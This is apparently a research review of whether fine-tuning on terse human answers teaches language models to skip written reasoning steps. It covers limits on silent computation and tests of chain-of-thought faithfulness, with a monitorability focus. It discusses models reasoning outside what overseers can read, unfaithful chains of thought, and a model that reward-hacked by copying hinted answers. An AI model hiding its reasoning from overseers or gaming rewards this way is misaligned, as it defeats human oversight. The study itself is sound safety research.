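Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Thinking-Language Modeling Gap in Large Language Models*, show that a model can learn to skip a premise even when the writer leaves nothing out. A person who reads "heating a gas makes it expand if the pressure stays the same" has both premises by the end of the sentence, but a model predicting it word by word must predict "expand" before it reaches the pressure. According to their Proposition 2.3, a model trained on text that gives one premise (C1), then the answer, then the other premise (C2) learns to draw the conclusion from C1 alone, averaging over the possible values of C2.

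The order matters a great deal for explanations. Suppose the pharmacist in the training data follows every "yes" with "your kidneys are healthy", so the model learns to almost always do the same. It will say yes to 80% of the customers for whom C1 holds, without any information about their kidneys, and then tell them that their kidneys are healthy. One in five of those customers will have bad kidneys. The explanation is easy to read and appears to supply the missing step, but it had no part in producing the answer.

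Proposition 2.3 describes what a model predicts before it has seen C2. The model may still use C2 when a prompt states it, since it may have learned from other texts why kidneys matter. Examples in which the pharmacist asks about the customer's kidneys before answering could also teach the model to ask.

Liu and Chen's team also argue that a model can neglect even a premise that is in the prompt, if the wording makes it hard to recognise. They tested gpt-4o-mini on sentences such as "The manager promoted the housekeeper because she appreciated the dedication", asking whom "she" refers to. They varied whether an extra sentence gave a clue and how many unhelpful sentences surrounded it. They told the model to think step by step throughout.

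| Extra clue | No unhelpful sentences | Two | More than two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out the wrong person | 76% | 56% | 54% |
| Shows that the right person is possible | 69% | 65% | 59% |
| None | 67% | 51% | 48% |

Accuracy fell from 76% in the most explicit version to 48% in the most implicit, which is no better than guessing between two people. Asking the model to expand on the relevant information raised accuracy by about six points in the hardest version. This is weak evidence about what a model learns from terse answers, because the experiment tested reading implicit text rather than imitating it, and because it mixed implicitness with other difficulties. Leaving out a clue removes information, and unhelpful sentences can distract a reader from even a plain statement.

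### When the model can work the step out

If the question contains all the information needed for a missing step, a model can reduce its loss by learning to compute that step without writing it out. Researchers have trained models to do something like this in several experiments.

In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on full solutions to algebra problems written in unfamiliar symbols. They taught it to solve each problem in a stated number of steps, then asked it to use fewer. At first, only 8% of its solutions that were one step shorter were correct. The team added the correct short solutions to the full ones, retrained the model and repeated the process five times. A model trained on the final mixture, with no instruction about length, wrote an average of 2.43 steps, down from 3.19, and its accuracy stayed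 at about 99.8%. On addition, the average fell from 2.86 steps to 1.46, but the model first needed examples in which the researchers had removed or merged steps.

These results directly support the claim that models copy omissions, at least on simple tasks. They are weaker evidence on whether a model can make up for the omissions in human answers. Liu and Guo's team kept a short solution only if the model had reached the right answer with it, so the training data left out steps the model could do without. People leave out what their listener can supply, which may be quite different from what the model can supply.

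Also in 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber removed the written steps altogether. They trained models on complete chains of thought, then gradually deleted each chain until only the answer remained. As Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning through Internalization*, this worked very well on arithmetic such as multiplication, which models otherwise seem unable to learn from answers alone.

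Tsilivis and colleagues studied what replaces the deleted steps. In one of their tasks, which resembles moving the hour hand of a clock, the model receives a starting position and a list of numbers to add, and must say where the hand ends up. In the full version it writes the position after every addition. For a given number of parameters, wide models with few layers learned to do without these written steps more reliably than narrow models with many. This is the opposite of what one might expect if the model instead computed the positions one after another in successive layers.

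That result makes more sense if the model takes a shortcut. It can add all the numbers and find the remainder once, without computing the positions in between. The model can therefore reach an answer through real computation that it doesn't write out and that includes none of the omitted steps. Such shortcuts can also be fragile. As Tsilivis and colleagues removed more of the chain, accuracy fell on lists of numbers drawn differently from the training lists. Liu and Guo's team found no such decline on longer problems, possibly because they shortened the solutions only partly and kept the full ones in the training data.

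Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that a simplified one-layer model can learn a hidden parity rule if training first includes the written steps and then gradually removes them. The rule asks whether an odd number of the inputs in an unknown subset equal 1, and it is computationally hard to learn from bare answers. Terse answers may therefore teach silent steps mainly to models that have already learned to write those steps out. Large language models often have, since they train on textbooks before conversations. In further experiments, a fixed mixture of long and short chains of reasoning was sometimes enough, and ordinary fine-tuning data is closer to such a mixture than to gradual removal.

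A model that learns to combine steps may have trouble separating them. Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, trained two models with about 3 billion parameters on long arithmetic problems whose solutions covered two operations in each written step. The models could then solve longer problems with an even number of operations, but they did little better than chance when the number was odd and one operation had to stand alone. This happened even when the training solutions named both operations and left out only the intermediate value.

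The models could presumably do a single addition before this training, so they may have learned a rigid format rather than lost an ability. The next stage of training supports this interpretation. Matsutani and colleagues trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems with an odd number of operations, rewarding only correct answers, and the models learned to solve them. Their responses became much longer as their scores began to rise, then shorter again. Matsutani and colleagues think the models first split the combined steps apart and later used single steps only where necessary. If the same is true outside this artificial task, reinforcement learning could restore some of the steps that a reasoning model learns to omit through imitation, but only where writing them helps it get the answer right.

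Gradual removal has been much less successful on complex reasoning. In *When Internalization Fails* (2026), Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using chains of thought from two stronger reasoning models. Progressively shortening the chains during training gave little benefit, which they attribute to the length and variety of the reasoning. When they cut off the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens, models with standard fine-tuning wrote more text after the cut. An overseer who saw only the official chain of thought would have concluded that the model was reasoning less, although some of the reasoning had probably moved into the reply.

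### How much a model can do without writing

Researchers can measure a model's silent reasoning by making it answer at once. Ryan Greenblatt did this with easy mathematics problems in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* in December 2025. He estimated how long a person would take on problems that a model has a 50% chance of solving without writing anything first. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was about 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would reach almost nine minutes a year later. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than its predecessors, which also suggests continuing growth.

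Such tests can underestimate what a model could learn to do. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research recommends measuring the ability after substantial fine-tuning on similar tasks. Fine-tuning on terse answers could provide some of that training.

The design of today's models still limits how long a silent chain of reasoning can be. Nearly all of them are transformers, which produce each new token by passing text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, both for the current token and for earlier ones. But a result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. If every step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the model eventually runs out of layers and has to write something down.

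The limit applies to steps in sequence, not to the total amount of work. A model can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. It can't follow 1,024 instructions in ten rounds if each depends on the outcome of the last, unless it finds a shortcut like the one for the clock. Filler text before the answer gives a model more places to work in parallel, but no more layers.

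Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of basic operations, such as additions and multiplications, between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. These bounds count basic operations rather than reasoning steps, and even a simple inference may take many operations.

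A closely related measure suggests that depth will continue to grow slowly while developers keep the present design. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a September 2026 post, gives this approximation for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

Here width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token, and text length is in tokens. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width adds only 240, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Among openly available models with written reasoning, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000.

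Models' ability to reason without writing out steps can still improve faster than their depth grows. In the November version of their paper, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Models have become much better at answering without written reasoning since GPT-4 came out in 2023, so most of the improvement probably comes from what they have learned to do with each layer.

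A different design, used in some experimental models, could remove the limit almost entirely by feeding the model's internal state back to the first layer without turning it into a word. If the 60-layer model did this 1,000 times in a row, its depth would rise from 5,160 to about 5.2 million. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report depth partly so that outsiders can notice such a change before it makes written reasoning less informative.

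Even with current designs, the limit gives an overseer little help with everyday terse answers. The pharmacist's reply left out six steps, but a model can do some of them at the same time, such as looking up what kinds of drugs lisinopril and ibuprofen are. Current models have more than enough layers for that.

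## Do models trained on human-written solutions skip steps?

Developers can teach a model to reason by training it on solutions that people wrote for other people, such as textbook answers and notes on competition problems. These solutions show many more steps than a pharmacist's reply, but they still leave some out, so a model that imitates them could learn to skip steps too. Experiments with this kind of training are relevant to the second claim in the argument about terse answers, that models copy the omissions in their training text, but most test it only indirectly because they measure accuracy.

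### How much experts leave out

*An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* reports that medical experts who describe a procedure to novices typically omit about 70% of the decisions needed to complete it. Surgical experts described 22% more steps on average when prompted with cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for getting experts to spell out the knowledge and decisions behind a skill. These figures don't show how much of the gap the prompting closed, because one counts decisions and the other counts steps.

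The pharmacist knew about the kidneys and chose not to mention them. The medical experts, by contrast, seem to leave things out because much of what they know from experience is unconscious. An expert who tries to explain everything may still omit something, so developers can't count on getting complete solutions just by asking for them.

Mathematicians also leave gaps on purpose. In *Intentional Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2003), the philosopher Don Fallis distinguished steps that the author worked through but didn't write down from steps that the author never worked through in detail. Mathematicians accept some gaps of both kinds. Line Edslev Andersen interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers, and found in *Acceptable Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) that refereeing limits certain kinds of gap in published work. Fallis's distinction also applies to models, which may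 compute an omitted step without writing it down or not compute it at all.

Human solutions also tend to be shorter than a model's. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) reports that on algebra problems from the MATH competition set, human solutions average 162 tokens and GPT-4's average 327. One problem asks for the distance between the points (0, 15) and (8, 0). The human solution names the distance formula and immediately fills in the numbers, while GPT-4 first writes out the formula and explains its symbols. Most readers who know the formula don't need that explanation, so a solution half as long doesn't necessarily contain half the reasoning.

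### Thought leaps

*Mind the Gap* (2025) formally defines a gap in a written solution. Let s₀ be the question and s₁ to sₙ the written steps. A function V(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) is true if the move from one step to the next is detailed and logically sound enough to follow. If V is false, there is a "thought leap" between the two steps. The missing steps are those that, if inserted between the two, would make V true for every move from the first to the second.

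For example, one problem is to find how many times someone must throw two eight-sided dice to be sure of getting the same total twice. The original solution gives the range of totals as 2 to 16, then goes straight to 15 + 1 = 16 throws. It omits that there are 15 possible totals, and a reader who subtracted 2 from 16 would expect 14.

Whether a move is detailed enough depends on the reader, as with coverage, and the definition doesn't specify which reader decides. A competition winner may easily follow a move that skips too much for a beginner.

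The researchers created leaps artificially to find out how they affect a model. They started with MetaMathQA, a collection of 395,000 problems and solutions reworked from existing mathematics sets, and treated each line of a solution as a step. They kept the last line, which explains the answer, and deleted either one, two or three of the earlier lines at random or all of them. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on each version for 200 training updates, testing it after every ten on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

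| Lines removed from each solution | Accuracy after 40 updates | Accuracy after 200 updates | Average of the last ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 68% | 69% |
| One | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| Two | 46% | 60% | 56% |
| Three | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| All but the last | 15% | 14% | 16% |

The scores vary from test to test, especially when two or three lines are missing, so the last column is the most reliable guide. More training didn't eliminate the gap.

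Without any fine-tuning, the same model solved 54% of these problems when its prompt included four worked examples. Fine-tuning on solutions with three lines missing therefore seems to have made it worse at them. The model may have learned to state answers before it had written enough of the working to get them right, which is likelier than its having forgotten arithmetic after so little training. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but during training that instruction had come with solutions that skipped steps.

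Chung, Hou and colleagues at Google reported a similar effect in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022). They trained the Flan models to follow instructions on a very large number of tasks, most of which called for short answers. The models became worse at step-by-step reasoning if this training included no examples of it, but adding just nine datasets with written reasoning prevented this decline. This suggests that a model can learn from many terse answers and still reason in writing, as long as some of its examples show the steps.

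The deletion experiment probably exaggerates the harm of human omissions. People tend to leave out what their listener can supply, but random deletion is just as likely to remove the one line that makes a solution work. A solution to a school problem may also have only four or five lines, so removing three leaves only one or two. And the experiment measured accuracy, not legibility or coverage. The drop in accuracy suggests that the models were skipping steps they needed, but *Mind the Gap* doesn't report how many steps they wrote.

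### Filling the gaps

The same researchers also tried the reverse, adding missing steps to existing solutions. They took a different collection with unusually complete solutions, deleted up to three steps from most of them, and trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to find each gap and fill it. On solutions it had not seen, 78% of the gaps it reported were real, and it found 78% of those that existed. A general-purpose model ten times the size, without special training, scored 34% on both measures.

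They then ran the repair model over two popular training sets. In NuminaMath, which draws on exams, competitions and online forums, it made about 1.6 million insertions in 859,000 solutions, or nearly two per solution. It made almost as many in MetaMathQA. If the model is roughly right, gaps are common in the data developers use to teach models mathematical reasoning. But the model may find too many gaps, because four-fifths of the solutions it trained on had something missing.

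Training Llama 3.1 8B on the repaired NuminaMath solutions instead of the originals raised its average score on six mathematics tests by 5.87 points, from 43.9% to 49.7%. The gains for the three other combinations of model and training set were 1.4, 3.4 and 3.4 points.

A control experiment inserted steps at random places to test whether any extra text would have helped as much. In the same three combinations, this gained 0.0, 1.8 and 0.6 points, so where the steps went mattered. The control is less convincing for the largest gain, where random insertion did better than targeted insertion on a set of olympiad problems and nearly as well on a set of 40 competition problems that contributed much of the improvement. Some of that gain may have come from training on more text written by a model that specialises in mathematics.

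Models trained on complete solutions kept their advantage after reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original NuminaMath and another on the repaired version, then gave both the same further training with rewards for correct answers. The first copy's average score rose to 60.9% and the second's to 64.0%. This is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning automatically makes up for gaps in earlier training, although Matsutani and colleagues found on artificial arithmetic that it can sometimes teach a model to write out steps it had learned to combine.

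### Polished solutions and worked-out ones

People usually solve a problem before they write up the solution, and the write-up omits the false starts and the search for a method. *REL* (Simonds and Lau, 2024) compared write-ups with fuller records of the solving process as training material. It used problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition with concise official solutions. For the fuller records, a solver talked through each problem aloud, and speech recognition transcribed the guesses, simpler cases and changes of plan. Language models then expanded the transcripts, and people edited the result.

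Simonds and Lau fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, which got 6.7% of the test problems right before training. After training on 100 worked-out solutions, it got 18.9% right, and the average length of its solutions rose from 826 to 2,152 tokens. When it was trained on the official solutions instead, it got 4 to 6% right, even with 1,000 examples. Its solutions became "increasingly terse" as the number of these examples grew, mirroring the official style. This is the most direct evidence here that a model copies the brevity of human solutions in its written reasoning, although they report no measurements of how terse it became.

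The experiment was small and somewhat untidy. The worked-out solutions came from one solver, Simonds. The paper describes its test set inconsistently, in one place as the 30 problems from 2024 and in another as problems from 2023 and earlier, the years that also supplied the training examples. The percentages fit three attempts at each of 30 problems, which would mean 17 correct answers out of 90 for the model trained on worked-out solutions and 5 for the one trained on 1,000 official solutions. The worked-out solutions also weren't purely human. Language models had expanded the transcripts, partly because solvers had trouble putting their implicit steps into words even when talking aloud, which is the problem cognitive task analysis tries to solve.

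Length can't fully explain the difference, because long human solutions can also make poor training material. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked experienced competition solvers to write up 50 problems and record their thinking in great detail. The team revised the solutions three times, first adding headings for failed attempts, then adding simpler versions of each problem, and finally putting the steps in the order someone might discover them. People tend to write the conclusion before the support, which hides how they found it.

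They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on each version and tested it on 256 competition problems. For comparison, they trained it on solutions that QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, wrote for the same 50 problems.

| Training solutions | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human, first version | 2,679 | 5.5% |
| Human, fourth version | 3,171 | 4.5% |
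| Human, fourth version, edited by a language model | 1,367 | 10.0% |
| Reasoning model | 3,444 | 19.3% |

The human solutions were nearly as long as the reasoning model's, but the model trained on them learned much less. When an ordinary chat model edited them, they became less than half as long, yet the accuracy of the model trained on them doubled. The length of the reasoning model's solutions made little difference to accuracy, which was 20% with solutions of about 2,400 tokens and 22% with about 7,900.

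Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions varied too much in style for the model to learn from only 50 of them. The solutions may also still have had gaps, since a long solution can explain the easy parts at length and skip a hard one. Nobody scored them for missing steps, so the experiment rules out brevity as the main problem but leaves open whether missing steps were.

### Incomplete or unfamiliar?

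Another possible explanation is that human text makes poor training material because it is unfamiliar to the model, not because it is short. Ren and colleagues measure familiarity by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. Before any fine-tuning, both models they tested had considerably higher perplexity on human solutions than on solutions by other language models.

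To separate familiarity from detail, the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers, keeping the meaning but changing the wording. On MATH algebra, Mistral 7B scored 30% when trained on the more familiar wording (perplexity 2.1) and 23% when trained on the less familiar wording (perplexity 4.7). On GSM8K, the scores were 60% and 55%. If the paraphrases really contained the same steps, the differences must come from the wording.

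Training on more detailed solutions didn't reliably improve Mistral's scores. Mistral scored 20.6% on MATH algebra after training on the human solutions and 30.2% after training on GPT-4's ordinary answers. It scored only 23.9% after training on longer GPT-4 answers with explicit steps, which averaged 452 tokens instead of 327. In another test, Mistral answered the questions itself and GPT-4 corrected its mistakes with as few changes as possible. The corrected answers were about a fifth shorter than GPT-4's own across five sets of tasks, but training Mistral on them worked about equally well.

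Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found that wrong solutions written by a model can be better training material than correct human ones. They had a 27-billion-parameter model solve MATH problems and separated the solutions with correct answers from those with incorrect ones. A 2-billion-parameter model from the same family learned more from either set than from the correct human solutions. Its best score was 23%, compared with 17% after training on the human solutions. That 17% was no better than its score with four examples in its prompt and no training on the solutions. Having a language model paraphrase the human solutions also helped. The paraphrases could have helped because their wording was more familiar, but the model may also have filled in some gaps in the solutions.

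One could test the two explanations by training models on four versions of the same solutions: with and without gaps, each in human wording and in the model's own. Rewording should help if unfamiliar wording is the problem, and filling the gaps should help if missing steps are. The test should also measure how many of the necessary steps the trained models write out. A model that struggles with unfamiliar but complete solutions may get more answers wrong while still showing all its steps, which would matter much less to an overseer.

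However, a gap also makes text less familiar to the model. Suppose a model gives "15 + 1" a probability of 0.9 after reading that two eight-sided dice have 15 possible totals, but only 0.3 if the solution leaves that sentence out. The loss on "15 + 1" rises from 0.11 to 1.20, although its wording hasn't changed. Researchers would therefore need to match the versions for perplexity on the words away from the gaps, and analyze the words just after each gap separately.

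Two existing experiments each approximate half of this test. Deleting lines from MetaMathQA removed steps without changing the remaining wording, and accuracy fell. Accuracy also changed when GPT-4's answers were paraphrased with their steps intact. Steps and wording probably both matter, so poor results from training on human solutions aren't enough to show that a model has learned to skip steps.

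### Gaps that do little harm

Recent work suggests that complete reasoning is not always better to learn from. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, studied reasoning models' long chains of thought, which often repeat checks and follow dead ends. They shortened 1,000 of these chains in different ways, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them, and averaged its scores on two mathematics tests and one science test.

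| What remained of each chain of thought | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 73.5% |
| The beginning and the end | 75.2% |
| Steps chosen at random | 70.9% |
| A condensed version by another language model | 60.1% |

Cutting out the middle of the chains did no harm, but keeping only a random selection of steps did some. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model lost almost six points with the random selection and again none with the middle cut. The effect of leaving out steps therefore depends on which steps they are. The middle of these chains was largely redundant, which is rarely true of a polished competition solution.

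The condensed version most resembles a polished human solution, since it was meant to keep only the essential reasoning. It was also by far the worst to learn from. Hwang and colleagues think condensing disrupted the wording and structure of the reasoning, so unfamiliarity may again be part of the reason.

The models also didn't simply learn to leave out the middle of their reasoning. Training on the cut chains shortened the reasoning on problems where ordinary training led to chains of more than 15,000 tokens, and lengthened it on problems with shorter chains. This is evidence against a simple version of the worry, that a model's reasoning will omit whatever its training text omits. It is weaker evidence about terse answers, which have nothing before the conclusion to show the model how to begin.

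*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues, reports that several studies found much worse reasoning in models fine-tuned without any written steps. When steps are included, the best amount of detail varies. In one study the survey describes, accuracy was highest at a middling length, which was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. Yu, Guo and colleagues warn that many such findings are only correlations, because longer chains also tend to differ in their structure, the difficulty of their problems and the model that wrote them.

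If the best length does shrink as models improve, developers who care only about accuracy will have less reason to fill the gaps in their training data. Stronger models could learn from sparser solutions and still answer correctly, but human overseers would need as many written steps as before. The deletion experiment used a model with 8 billion parameters, so a much larger one might lose less accuracy from the same missing lines and still learn to skip those steps.

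Some developers avoid the problem by not training the model to imitate human solutions. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* that such solutions may be concise or unlike the model's own reasoning. Their method uses the training problems' reference solutions only as hints. The model first tries each problem without a hint. If every attempt fails, it sees the beginning of the reference solution the next time, and more of it after each further failure. When a hint leads to a better answer, the model trains on its own solution as though there had been no hint. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 26.8% on four mathematics tests after this training, compared with 19.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

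The amount of help mattered. In one experiment, a model that also reads images received the complete hint every time. It soon earned high rewards by copying out the answer in a few tokens with almost no reasoning, and it did poorly on new problems without hints.

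## Does fine-tuning on answers without steps make stated reasoning less faithful?

A model fine-tuned on bare answers can still write out its reasoning when asked. But the training may have taught it to get an answer directly from the question, in which case the steps it writes may not affect the answer. An overseer would then read a complete and sensible chain of thought that the model didn't use. Researchers test for this by changing the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes too.

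### Tampering with the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed tests that much later work has adopted. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. They then altered the chains in four ways and asked the model for its answer again.

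| Change to the chain | What the result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need to write the missing sentences | Whether the model did the remaining steps silently or had settled on the answer before it began |
| Add a mistake and let the model continue | If the answer changes, the model uses what it has written | If the answer stays the same, whether the model ignored the step or corrected it |
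| Replace it with dots | If accuracy improves on answering at once, the model benefits from extra room to compute, whatever the words | Whether the model does other silent work while it writes real words |
| Reword it | If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that a reader can't see | Whether the chain gives the real reasons for the answer |

The dots brought no improvement, so this model wasn't using the chain just as extra time to compute. Rewording the chain barely changed accuracy, so the wording probably contained no hidden code. The effect of cuts and mistakes depended heavily on the questions. The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over every point where the researchers cut the chain or added a mistake.

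| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Score for cuts | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Mixed exam subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its chains of thought most in algebra, where they also helped most, and hardly at all in school science, where it could answer the questions without them. Reliance and usefulness don't always go together, since on the logic questions the chain of thought changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

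Faithfulness requires more than reliance. Suppose a model recommends paracetamol partly because of a sentence it wrote about blood pressure and partly because the user mentioned disliking ibuprofen. If it never writes down the second reason, cutting the chain may still change the answer, so the chain will look faithful. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, therefore set three requirements. A chain must contain enough information to determine the answer (sufficiency), changing it must change the answer (necessity), and it must include everything in the prompt that influenced the answer (completeness). With P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer, completeness means:

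I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Someone who has read the chain can predict the answer almost as well without the prompt as with it. Cutting parts of the chain or inserting mistakes can show whether the model needs the chain to reach its answer, but these tests can't detect the unmentioned dislike of ibuprofen.

It is hard to measure even whether a model needs its chain of thought to reach its answer. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. The first model disclosed the hint's influence in 89% of its chains and the second in 54%. Yet the second model scored as more dependent on its chain on a measure based on hiding the chain from the model as it answered.

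### The nearest thing to a direct test

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) applied versions of these tests before and after fine-tuning. Their experiment is relevant to the third claim in the argument about terse answers, that training on replies also affects the chain of thought.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical licensing questions (MedQA), commonsense questions about short texts (CosmosQA) or school mathematics (GSM8K). The medical and commonsense examples gave only the answers. The mathematics examples included worked steps, because training on bare answers didn't improve accuracy there. The researchers then told each model to think step by step, cut off its reasoning after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps, and checked whether it still gave the same answer as with its full reasoning.

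After training on medical or commonsense answers, Llama was generally more likely than before to keep its answer when its chain of thought was cut short or partly replaced by dots, so its answers depended less on the written steps. On average, rewording the steps also changed its answers more often than before, which suggests that it was responding more to the phrasing and less to the logic. Faithfulness declined whether the researchers trained a smaller or a larger number of added parameters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly changed.

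Lobo and colleagues suggest that bigger models need smaller adjustments to learn a new task. GPT-4 may also have relied little on its stated reasoning before fine-tuning, since it usually kept its answer even when most of the chain of thought was missing.

Samples of Llama's writing raise doubts about what the tests detected. Asked about a man with a painful red eye, the original model wrote six steps that pointed to herpes simplex, then answered herpes zoster. After training on commonsense answers, the model wrote ten steps, nearly all of them repeating that the man had pain or blurry vision and that this was serious, and then gave the same answer. Cutting such a chain short doesn't change the answer because the chain contains no reasoning. In a mathematics problem about a wheat trader, a fine-tuned model left out the cost of transport and then repeated one sentence about 29 bags until it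 ran out of space.

At least in these samples, fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to reason in writing. This damage is much easier for an overseer to notice than a model that has learned to reason silently while writing a plausible chain of thought. Either problem would lower the measured faithfulness.

After training on mathematics examples that included steps, Llama's chains were more faithful than those of the models trained on bare answers. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the steps, because the subjects and the strength of the training also differed. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, was 20 times higher for the medical questions than for mathematics. Faithfulness may have been lower after training on bare answers simply because that training changed the model more.

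The experiment also differs from ordinary conversation. Most of the training targets were answers to multiple-choice questions, not replies to a person who could fill in what was left unsaid. A choice from a list implies even less about the reasoning than the pharmacist's reply does. The models are old, and none of them was a reasoning model. Lobo and colleagues report no significance tests for the changes and warn that measures of faithfulness are still at an early stage.

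### Are the missing steps to blame?

*On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result for the same Llama model. Agarwal and Lakkaraju also worked on this study. The researchers mainly wanted to train models to be more faithful, but for comparison they also fine-tuned Llama on questions and correct answers without steps. They measured how the model's probability for its final answer changed as they revealed more of its chain of thought. A higher score means the model relied more on the chain.

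| Training given to Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness on LogiQA | Faithfulness on AQuA | Faithfulness on TruthfulQA | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Bare answers | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 75% |
| The model's own most faithful chains | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 55% |

Training on bare answers made reliance much higher for the logic questions, slightly higher for algebra, and no different for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The same training had little effect on GPT-3.5.

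The results may conflict because the experiments used different measures. Lobo and colleagues counted changed answers, while Ley and colleagues used probabilities, which can shift a great deal without changing the answer. The type of question may also matter, because an 8-billion-parameter model can probably learn to answer many medical questions from memory. That is harder for logic and algebra, so the model may still have needed its written steps for those questions. Neither experiment tests these explanations. Together, the experiments give no firm reason to expect that training on answers without steps makes reasoning less faithful in general.

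Imitation may also make a model's answers depend less on its steps when the examples do include steps. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, replaced models' written steps with random ones, and separately added a wrong suggestion to the question. Ideally, a model's answer should depend on its steps and not on the suggestion. Random steps cut GPT-4's accuracy from 82% to 4% on multiplication, but only from 95% to 93% on school word problems.

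They then compared training methods and found that instruction tuning and imitating a stronger model's long chains of thought both weakened the link between steps and answer. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers strengthened it. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) reports a similar effect of imitation in Mistral-7B, where supervised fine-tuning generally made the answer depend more directly on the question and less on the written steps.

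If imitating complete chains of reasoning also weakens the link between a model's stated reasoning and its answer, missing steps can't be the whole explanation. The reinforcement learning results are more reassuring about reasoning models, whose training rewards writing that helps them reach correct answers.

### Do larger models rely less on what they write?

Lanham and colleagues also compared chat models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, using a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight question sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model. In a separate test on addition, models relied less on the chain when they were larger and when the sums were easier. The researchers suggested choosing a less capable model where faithful explanations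 are important.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found similar trends in other model families but questioned the measure of faithfulness. A weak model that always chooses option A and an expert model that always knows the answer both give the same answer with and without a chain of thought, so both look completely unfaithful.

To correct for such habits, they divided the score by how often a model picks the same letter after the options are reordered. With four options, the model that always chooses A gets 1 / 1 = 1, while the expert gets about 1 / 0.25 = 4. After this correction, unfaithfulness rose closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). The measure may therefore mostly reflect which models can already answer the questions correctly. An expert who didn't need to write anything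 down might still explain their reasons honestly.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, October 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about size. Xin gave 25 open models a task in which every correct step is known. Four letters sit in four boxes, and the model must follow a list of swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one arrangement in the chain with a wrong one and let the model continue.

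For example, if the boxes hold A, B, C, D, swapping the first two gives B, A, C, D. Suppose Xin changes this to C, A, B, D, and the next instruction is to swap the last two. A model that relies on its written steps will write C, A, D, B, while one that keeps track silently can return to the correct arrangement, B, A, D, C.

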